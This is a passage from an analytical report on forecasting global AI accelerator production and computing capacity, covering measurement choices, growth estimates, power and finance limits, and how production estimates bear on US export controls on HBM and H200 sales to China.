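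Moving wafers from B300s to Rubins therefore doubles the computing power, although it reduces the number of accelerators. The gain is even larger if memory limits production.

### The choice of measure

Processors work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones. H100-equivalents are normally based on 8-bit speeds, but the 910C can't use the 8-bit floating-point format directly, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds and counts a 910C as 0.77 H100s. For a program written for that 8-bit format, the 910C would have to work at its 16-bit speed and would match only about 0.38 H100s.

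Newer chips also have a 4-bit mode, which the H100 lacks. A Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as a B300 at 8 bits, under the assumption above, but 2.6 times as fast at 4 bits. Both ratios are valid, but a forecaster who compares the B300's rating in one format with the Rubin's in the other will get the growth rate wrong.

Some work also depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on its arithmetic speed. The next table compares the B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

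| Measure | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.5 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 6.8 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 5 petaflops | 1 petaflop | 5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second | 4 terabytes per second | 2 |

Forecasts of total output also depend on how computing power is measured. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2028 production would be about 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed and 3.2% by memory bandwidth. In that forecast, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei. For each gigabyte, Nvidia's chips have nine times as much arithmetic speed but only 2.9 times as much bandwidth. Multiplying the HBM ratio by each of these makes Nvidia's output about 100 times Huawei's by arithmetic speed and 32 times by bandwidth.

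Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) proposes an index for inference, the running of trained models, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast of how many agents the world can run could therefore be far too low if it measured capacity in H100-equivalents.

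These figures all use the chips' rated performance. Epoch AI thinks the gap between Huawei and Nvidia is probably wider in practice, because Nvidia's more mature software uses more of its chips' capacity.

### Stock and yearly additions

Each year's production adds to the stock of available computing power. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, estimates that this stock was 21.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the stock tripled that year, and new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. These figures imply that the world added about 14.2 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 5.3 million in 2024.

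The table extends the series, assuming that additions grow 2.5-fold a year and that no chips retire.

| Year | Added (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year-end (millions) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14.2 | 21.3 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 35.5 | 56.8 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 88.8 | 145.6 | 2.6× |

Nvidia's 23 million would be 65% of the 2026 additions, close to its share of existing capacity, which Epoch AI puts at over 66%. The agreement is useful because Epoch AI derived the 23 million from memory supply, while the 2.5-fold growth rate comes from chip sales.

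Retirements have little effect on total computing power while sales grow this fast. Epoch AI thinks accelerators typically last three to six years. If sales grew steadily by 2.5 times each year, chips more than three years old would make up only 6% of all the computing power ever sold, and those more than six years old less than 1%. If sales stopped growing and chips lasted four years, a quarter of the stock would soon be retiring each year, and the total would stop growing.

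The delay between sale and installation currently matters more. If accelerators take three months to go into service, the working stock is 20% smaller than the stock sold, and if they take six months, it is 37% smaller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for such a delay when estimating OpenAI's computing power from Nvidia's sales.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as the typical time to build a large cluster, although xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. A forecaster shouldn't add all of this time to the delay, because companies usually start building before the chips arrive. If a building is late, its accelerators may sit in storage, but a sales-based estimate will still count them.

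### How fast is capacity growing?

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published the most recent estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). They found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. To get it, Epoch AI converted each quarter's sales to H100-equivalents, took logarithms and fitted a straight line:

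ln(H100-equivalents sold in a quarter) = a + b × years

The yearly growth factor is e^b, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ b. Growth of 3.3 times a year means doubling every seven months, and 2.5 times a year means doubling every nine months.

The quarterly data behind the earlier estimate also show the slowdown. Nvidia and Google sold about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 and 693,000 a year later, an increase of 5.9 times. Total sales by the five designers in the data then rose from 925,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. That is 2.6-fold a year. (Epoch AI later cut its Trainium2 count, but this barely changes the result.)

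The 3.3-fold estimate may be a little high because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in 2024. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal because it estimates that they accounted for less than 10% of chip production in the quarter they were added. In its own table, however, they account for one-fourth of that quarter's computing power. From early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, sales grew 4.1-fold a year if these companies are counted only at the end of the period, and 3.7-fold if they are excluded entirely.

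| Source | What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Stock of Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Quarterly sales | since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Epoch AI | World stock | 2025 | 3× |
| Epoch AI | New installations | 2025 | 2.7× |
| Juniewicz and You | Quarterly sales | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Li | 8-bit capacity | one year, reported November 2026 | 2.6× |
| Li | Capacity to run agents | one year, reported November 2026 | 4.6× |

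It isn't clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI reports some signs of a slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026, when the data end. A new generation can abruptly raise the total computing power shipped. Venkat Somala and Josh You report in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but twice as much computing power, because the newer chips were faster.

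### Earlier forecasts

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) used planned growth in packaging and memory to ask whether AI training could keep expanding about fourfold a year. It assumed production would grow 30% to 100% a year. According to The Decoder, its central result was that by 2030 there would be enough capacity to provide 100 million H100-equivalents for AI training, which would support a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

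The size of a training run follows from the number of chips:

operations = H100-equivalents × operations per second × share of rated speed achieved × seconds

At 40% of their rated speed, 100 million H100s would need about 260 days for that run using 16-bit numbers, or 130 days using 8-bit numbers. We can't check the 2030 forecast yet, but we can compare the growth it assumes with growth in 2025. TSMC's CoWoS output roughly doubled that year if its capacity rose steadily, and spending on HBM rose by 94%. Both increases are near the top of the forecast's assumed range.

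Nvidia used twice as many CoWoS wafers in 2025 as in 2024, but its unit sales rose only about 17%, from 3.8 million to 4.5 million. Each Blackwell takes up more of a wafer than a Hopper, and some of Nvidia's production went into stock. A forecaster could therefore have predicted packaging correctly and still been badly wrong about the number of accelerators. Despite the slower growth in Nvidia's unit sales, new computing power grew 2.7-fold worldwide.

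In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) made a similar estimate for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. Dean looked at bottlenecks in the supply chain and forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. About 1.65-fold would come from making more chips and 1.35-fold from making better ones.

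At that pace the stock would have been 18.4 million at the end of 2025, 14% below Cuofano's figure. By the end of 2026 it would be 41 million, compared with 57 million in the projection above. Even so, the forecast of the total has been more accurate than the forecasts of its two parts, volume and performance. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's unit count to grow only 1.3-fold in 2026, while its average accelerator will be equivalent to 3.9 H100s, up from 2.3 in the third quarter of 2025. Dean expected too much growth from volume and too little from performance, and the errors partly canceled out.

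Forecasts of packaging capacity have often been too low. Creative Strategies, which reviews its own record in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, had expected 25,000 to 30,000 CoWoS wafers per month in 2025. It later raised that to more than 80,000, above the 65,000 to 75,000 that others report for the end of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry enters giga cycle as AI infrastructure spending reshapes demand* gave a projection of more than 60% growth during 2026, while equipment makers' July forecast implies 86%. When demand stays strong, TSMC orders more machines, so a forecast based on its current plans soon goes out of date.

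Memory forecasts in dollars can mislead because higher prices raise revenue without adding computing power. Tom's Hardware also gave a forecast that HBM revenue would pass $100 billion by 2030. TrendForce's figures imply that it will do so in 2027, but mainly because of higher prices.

### One or two years ahead

Component data are most useful for forecasting about the next year. Because of equipment lead times and the packaging lag, TSMC can do little now to increase the number of accelerators sold in the next nine to eleven months, except convert old lines or send work to other firms.

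Forecasts for the second year are less certain, although construction plans still narrow the possibilities. For 2030, component data can show whether a forecast is physically plausible, but the range of possible outcomes is wide.

Even a good one-year forecast of components can give the wrong amount of computing power if a new design is late. JPMorgan's 2025 forecast for 2026, which included 5.7 million Rubins, had only 27% more Nvidia accelerators than Epoch AI now expects. But if each Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s, the forecast comes to about 55 million H100-equivalents, 2.4 times the 23 million Epoch AI expects.

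Manufacturers can also avoid a shortage by changing a chip's design, as Huawei did with the 950PR and Nvidia may do with Rubin Ultra. A forecast based only on HBM would leave out the 950PR, which accounts for about 43% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

### Power and money

A component forecast assumes that someone will buy the accelerators and have enough electricity to run them. At the B300's rated 1.4 kilowatts, 5.9 million accelerators would draw 8.3 gigawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. If data centers can't supply that much, the accelerators left without power may still appear in production and sales figures, but they won't add to the computing power in use.

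The same check works on forecasts that don't use component data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected from past trends that the leading supercomputer of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts. Two million is about a third of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, so chip supply alone probably wouldn't prevent such a machine from being built. Raising the money and finding nine gigawatts at one site look harder than getting the chips.

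Money could also limit total production. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth could slow, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

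Demand for AI gives companies a reason to keep buying accelerators, but they also need finance and data centers that are ready in time. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In an interview reposted by AI Gossip, Patel of SemiAnalysis said that the main limit on AI expansion had moved from CoWoS to power and then to data centers, and was now returning to chip manufacturing. Forecasts based on packaging and memory supply should be most reliable when chip manufacturing, rather than power or data centers, is the main limit.

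## Can production estimates show what export controls do?

Governments and analysts also use production estimates to judge export controls. The reasoning compares two numbers:

effect of a control = output without it − output with it

Analysts can estimate accelerator output under export controls from supplies of dies and memory, as they do for Huawei. To estimate the controls' effect, they must compare that output with what it would have been without the controls. Nobody can observe the latter, so it has to be modeled, and the answer depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

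### Huawei with unlimited memory

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make at most about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone. With enough memory for every compute die China could make, they expected more than five million. By that comparison, the memory shortage would cut output by a factor of about 17. For 2025 the factor was only 1.5, with 805,000 accelerators instead of 1,175,000, because Huawei was still using its stockpile.

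The figure of five million depends on SMIC's capacity and yield. The table shows how many 910Cs SMIC could supply dies for in 2026 if it used every advanced wafer for them and 75% survived packaging.

| SMIC's advanced wafers in 2026 | At 20% die yield | At 40% die yield |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (Nikkei's output figure) | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |
| 630,000 (SemiAnalysis's capacity figures) | 3.6 million | 7.3 million |

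Only the highest of these results exceeds five million. Even then, five million 910Cs would take 69% of the wafers and 50 million Kirin phone chips another 26%. Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC could shift capacity away from phone chips because other Chinese phone makers can still buy from TSMC. They also believe Huawei gets its server CPUs and network switches from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's wafers for Ascends.

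Assuming unlimited memory is even less realistic. Allowing for packaging losses, five million 910Cs would need about 850 million gigabytes of HBM, roughly a fifth of the world's supply in 2026, and the memory makers had sold out for the year. Without the controls, Huawei could have bid for HBM, but it would have had to outbid Nvidia and Google for much of it. With 10% of the world's supply, it could have made about 2.3 million 910Cs.

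The 300,000 figure also leaves out the 950PR, which apparently needs no HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 production to equal 880,000 H100s. Five million 910Cs would equal 3.9 million H100s, or 4.4 times that forecast. With 10% of the world's HBM and its planned 950PRs, Huawei would reach the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s, or 2.5 times the forecast. Estimates of the effect of the HBM controls in 2026 could therefore range from a factor of 2.5 to 17.

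All of these comparisons remove only the restriction on memory. Five million 910Cs would cost about $46 billion at the average price that Huawei's 2025 revenue implies. Chinese companies seem to have had the money, since they ordered more than two million H200s, worth about $54 billion at the reported price. If the US had never restricted finished chips either, they would probably have bought many more from Nvidia and fewer from Huawei, so removing every control could lower Huawei's output while raising China's total computing power.

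China's requests are some evidence that memory was the tightest constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington during trade talks to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. Beijing may have had other reasons for this request, but it fits the supply estimates.

### The trace in world memory data

The effect of the HBM controls is also visible in world supply figures. In the last quarter of 2024, just before the controls took full effect, Epoch AI could not attribute 36% of HBM supply to Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. That share fell to 15% in the first quarter of 2025.

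But the share had already been high, at least 32% in every quarter of 2024. The dollar amount rose from at most $1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, which fits Samsung's reported rush of shipments to China in December. The share changed more after the fourth quarter.

A modeling error could have produced the fall in the unattributed share. If Epoch AI undercounted the designers' memory use in late 2024, the true figure would have to be 31% higher to bring the unattributed share down to 15%. An error that large in one quarter but not the next seems unlikely. A timing error could be much smaller. If $730 million of the memory use that Epoch AI assigned to early 2025, or 13% of the designers' use in that quarter, belonged in late 2024, the unattributed share would be 26% in both quarters. Epoch AI could have made such an error because it had to guess when Nvidia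 made the H20s that Nvidia later wrote down.

Annual figures are much better evidence because they depend less on timing. In Epoch AI's estimates, unattributed HBM fell from $6.3 billion in 2024, or 34% of the market, to $3.6 billion in 2025, or 10%. Moving the $730 million from 2024 to 2025 would still leave a large fall, from 30% to 12%.

Demand from the four designers was also rising, as Epoch AI noted in its May 2026 announcement. That could have pushed other buyers out even without controls. But some Chinese buyers rushed to stockpile before the deadline and others later turned to smugglers, so Chinese demand had not disappeared.

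Comparing the two years also exaggerates the lasting effect of the controls, because the deadline moved purchases from 2025 into 2024. If $1.5 billion of the December shipments would otherwise have come in 2025, the unattributed shares would have been 26% and about 15%. The data therefore support the claim that controls reduced China's memory purchases, but they don't show how many fewer accelerators China made as a result.

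### Huawei as a percentage of Nvidia

Another approach is to compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's. McGuire did this for the Council on Foreign Relations, using assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei. His figure of 800,000 Huawei accelerators for 2025 is close to the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated, but his figure of 2 million for 2026 is a third higher than Epoch AI's estimate.

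| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei accelerators | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia accelerators | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's units as a share of Nvidia's | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei gains on Nvidia in units but falls behind in computing power because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. In this forecast, the average Huawei accelerator has a bit more than a quarter of the computing power of the average Nvidia accelerator in 2025, and about a twentieth in 2027. Epoch AI forecasts fewer accelerators from both companies but gets almost the same result for 2026, 3.8%.

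These percentages show how far behind Huawei is, but not how much of the gap export controls caused, since Nvidia was ahead before the controls began. McGuire attributes Huawei's slow progress largely to SMIC, which can't buy the equipment it needs to move beyond 7-nanometer chips. That explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an estimate of what SMIC could have made with the equipment.

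Some people argue that comparing individual chips misses the advantages of Huawei's larger systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs and has the rated computing power of about 296 H100s. An Nvidia rack with 72 B300s is rated at about 180 H100s. Huawei's system is therefore more powerful, but it uses more than five times as many accelerators.

However, larger systems don't increase the total supply of chips. On McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of its newer 8,192-chip SuperPods by 2027. Nvidia could build almost 300,000 comparable racks.

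Better connections might still help Huawei use more of its chips' rated speed. But if Nvidia's chips run at 40% of their rated speed, even a Huawei system running at 100% would gain only a factor of 2.5 on Nvidia, whose expected lead in total computing power for 2026 is a factor of 26. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C achieves about 60% of an H100's performance, less than the 77% its specifications suggest, so performance in practice may widen the gap instead.

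### Do controls speed up Chinese investment?

Controls could reduce China's output now but raise it later by encouraging investment. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022, when the US introduced its main chip controls, to $7.3 billion in 2024. That made Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, an equipment maker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion.

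This timing suggests that controls encouraged the spending, but Patel and colleagues point out that China's push for self-sufficiency began earlier. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM* attributes China's weakness in HBM and AI chip packaging more to underinvestment than to controls. HBM had become a priority for the memory industry only in the previous two years, so Chinese companies might have increased their investment even without the controls.

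Production estimates for 2025 and 2026 can't settle what export controls do, because new factories and processes take years to affect output. If controls cut output to a quarter of what it would have been but raised its annual growth from 60% to 100%, output would take about six years to reach the level it would have had without them. These figures are invented, but they show why a large early reduction doesn't rule out a smaller or even opposite effect later.

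### The H200 supply condition

Export rules can also use production estimates more directly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and less advanced chips to China. The bureau (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, had normally denied license applications for these exports. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions.

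One condition is that exports must not delay any US customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. A second is that production for China must not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users. Another condition limits total exports of each product to 50% of the amount shipped for use in the US, measured in computing power.

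The rule requires supporting data but doesn't explain how to calculate whether a diversion has occurred. It may also fail to cover memory supply. On a literal reading, its delay condition covers only the exporter's own products, and its diversion condition covers only foundry capacity. If Nvidia made H200s with HBM that it bought and AMD would otherwise have used, neither condition would clearly apply, because memory makers aren't foundries in the usual sense.

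The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) proposes a method for testing the supply conditions. It estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 2.1 million H200s, 75% of them to the US, so the 50% limit would allow exports of about 787,500. It puts the likely maximum for H200s and MI325Xs combined at one million.

According to the Institute, a million exported chips would give China about four times the computing power it could produce domestically in 2026. But a million H200s have roughly the computing power of a million H100s, which is only 1.1 times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. How much the exports matter to China therefore depends on which estimate of Chinese production is right.

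### Testing for a diversion

The Institute treats chips in stock and new production separately because Nvidia has already used the parts for chips in stock. Exporting a chip from stock deprives a US customer only if that customer would have bought it at the price China paid.

The evidence for that is mixed. Nvidia's worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests little demand. But the median price to rent an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. Chinese customers reportedly paid around $27,000 per chip, less than the US online price of $30,000 to $34,000 but more than the $17,000 to $19,000 that some buyers may pay. The Institute considers the public evidence of diversion from stock weak.

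For new production, the method asks three questions:

1. **Do the chips share inputs?** The H200 and B200 use the same kind of 8-high HBM3E stack, so a stack used in one is unavailable for the other. Their compute dies and packaging come from different but related TSMC processes, which share much of their equipment.
2. **Are those inputs scarce?** TSMC's C.C. Wei said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometer wafers was three times capacity. All three HBM suppliers had sold out for 2026, and packaging was also fully booked.
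3. **Would US customers otherwise get them?** Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to Rubins in March 2026 while it waited for China to approve imports. The Institute also estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the US.

The Institute concludes that new H200s for China would almost certainly displace chips for US customers. It estimates the number displaced by comparing how much memory each chip uses. An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s could equip 75,000 B200s. Those B200s would have about 1.7 times the combined computing power of the H200s, so the US would lose more computing power than China gained.

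### Is the supply fixed?

The figure of 75,000 is a maximum, as the Institute says, because it assumes that memory makers can't supply more HBM. It also assumes enough compute dies and packaging capacity for the B200s. The table applies the smallest-quotient rule to the parts freed by canceling 100,000 H200s, using the earlier figures for packages per wafer and ignoring yield losses.

| Input | Amount freed | Needed per B200 | B200s supported |
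|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 600,000 | 8 | 75,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 3,700 | 1/14 | 52,000 |
| Compute dies, or equivalent wafer area | 100,000 | 2 | 50,000 |

If all three inputs were as scarce as the Institute argues, the freed parts would make only 50,000 B200s. Those B200s would have about 1.1 times the computing power of the H200s, so the US loss would be only slightly larger than China's gain. The higher figure requires spare logic and packaging capacity. Even 50,000 could be too high, because the H200 uses a different version of CoWoS, and the outside firm Amkor reportedly handles most of the packaging for the Chinese orders.

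Dividing by the number of stacks also overstates the loss for accelerators with taller stacks. A B300 has eight stacks like a B200, but each contains 12 memory dies instead of eight. The 4.8 million memory dies in 100,000 H200s are enough for 50,000 B300s, while the Institute's method would give 75,000.

The loss would be smaller still if memory makers responded to the extra orders:

B200s lost = 75,000 × (1 − share of the H200s' memory that comes from added supply)

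If a third of the memory came from added supply, the loss would be 50,000 even with plenty of dies and packaging. Assuming fixed supply is reasonable for orders filled within a few months, because suppliers negotiate HBM sales 6 to 12 months ahead. It is less reasonable for H200 sales that continue for a year or more, because memory makers can move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM if they have the equipment.

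However, moving wafers can shift the shortage to other products. In early 2026, reports suggested that Nvidia would cut production of some gaming chips by 30% to 40% to save memory for AI. The condition on delays covers all of an exporter's advanced chips, so a shortage of gaming chips for US customers could also violate it.

Epoch AI says its component data could be used to examine the H200 supply condition. Its figures for late 2025 are more consistent with a memory shortage than a packaging shortage, but they end before any of the licensed exports took place.

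### How BIS has applied the rule

BIS approved far more exports than Nvidia appears to have made. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported in November that companies had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The committee's announcement doesn't explain how BIS tested the supply conditions.

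EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". The records include approvals of 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and four approvals of 75,000 AMD chips each (300,000 in total).

The AMD total is surprisingly high. Based on estimated sales of about 79,200 MI325Xs, the Institute for Progress calculated that the 50% limit would allow 29,600 exports. If the 300,000 approved chips are all MI325Xs, the approvals are about ten times that limit. Some may be for a different model, or AMD may have sold more in the US than outsiders estimated. BIS could also have approved more chips than AMD would be allowed to ship, since the limit applies to exports rather than approvals.

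The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressured staff to speed up approvals. If he did, staff may have had less time to examine the supply data, but the article doesn't show that any particular approval broke the rule.

Shipments were slow to begin. In February 2026, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but Shepardson and Freifeld reported that none had received any. In July, Kessler said only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

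China was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had reached ByteDance and Tencent under China's own licensing system. Low shipments therefore can't be attributed to US controls alone.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s. Making that many would displace up to 67,000 B200s by the Institute's method. But Nvidia could have supplied them all from the 700,000 H200s it had in stock at the end of 2025, in which case the sales would have displaced no new production. The chips could also have come from the roughly 250,000 H200s it made in early 2026.

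### What an enforcement agency would need

Public estimates are too imprecise to detect a diversion of this size. The 89,000 H200s contain about 13 million gigabytes of HBM, or 0.3% of the world's 2026 supply. Even a million H200s would contain only 3.6%, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates of that supply.

The Institute for Progress lists questions that BIS could ask exporters and their suppliers. The table compares the public evidence with the private records that would help answer several of these questions, and adds one about production dates.

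| Question | Public evidence | Private records |
|---|---|---|
| Would a US customer buy the chip at the Chinese price? | Online prices and a few reported discounts | Orders and price quotes |
| Did the export delay US orders? | General remarks about backlogs | Delivery times over the past 24 months |
| Were the shared inputs scarce? | Estimates of world supply and use | TSMC's utilization by process, and the share of orders HBM suppliers can fill |
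| Who would have used the capacity? | Reports of Nvidia changing its production plans | Other customers' orders and reservations |
| Did the chip come from old stock? | Reported totals for stock and new production | Production dates by serial number |

Nvidia can't answer all of these questions, because it doesn't know how TSMC would divide freed capacity among its other customers. BIS would have to ask TSMC and the memory makers, and the rule allows it to check certifications by any method it considers appropriate. Even their order books could make the shortage look larger than it is, since customers sometimes reserve more than they need.

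Public estimates are similarly limited in detecting smuggling. Epoch AI's scenario for 2025 implies about $450 million of smuggled HBM, or 1.3% of the market, which is too little to find by subtracting known uses from world supply. Investigators could use memory makers' shipment records to identify which distributors bought the stacks and decide where to look next.
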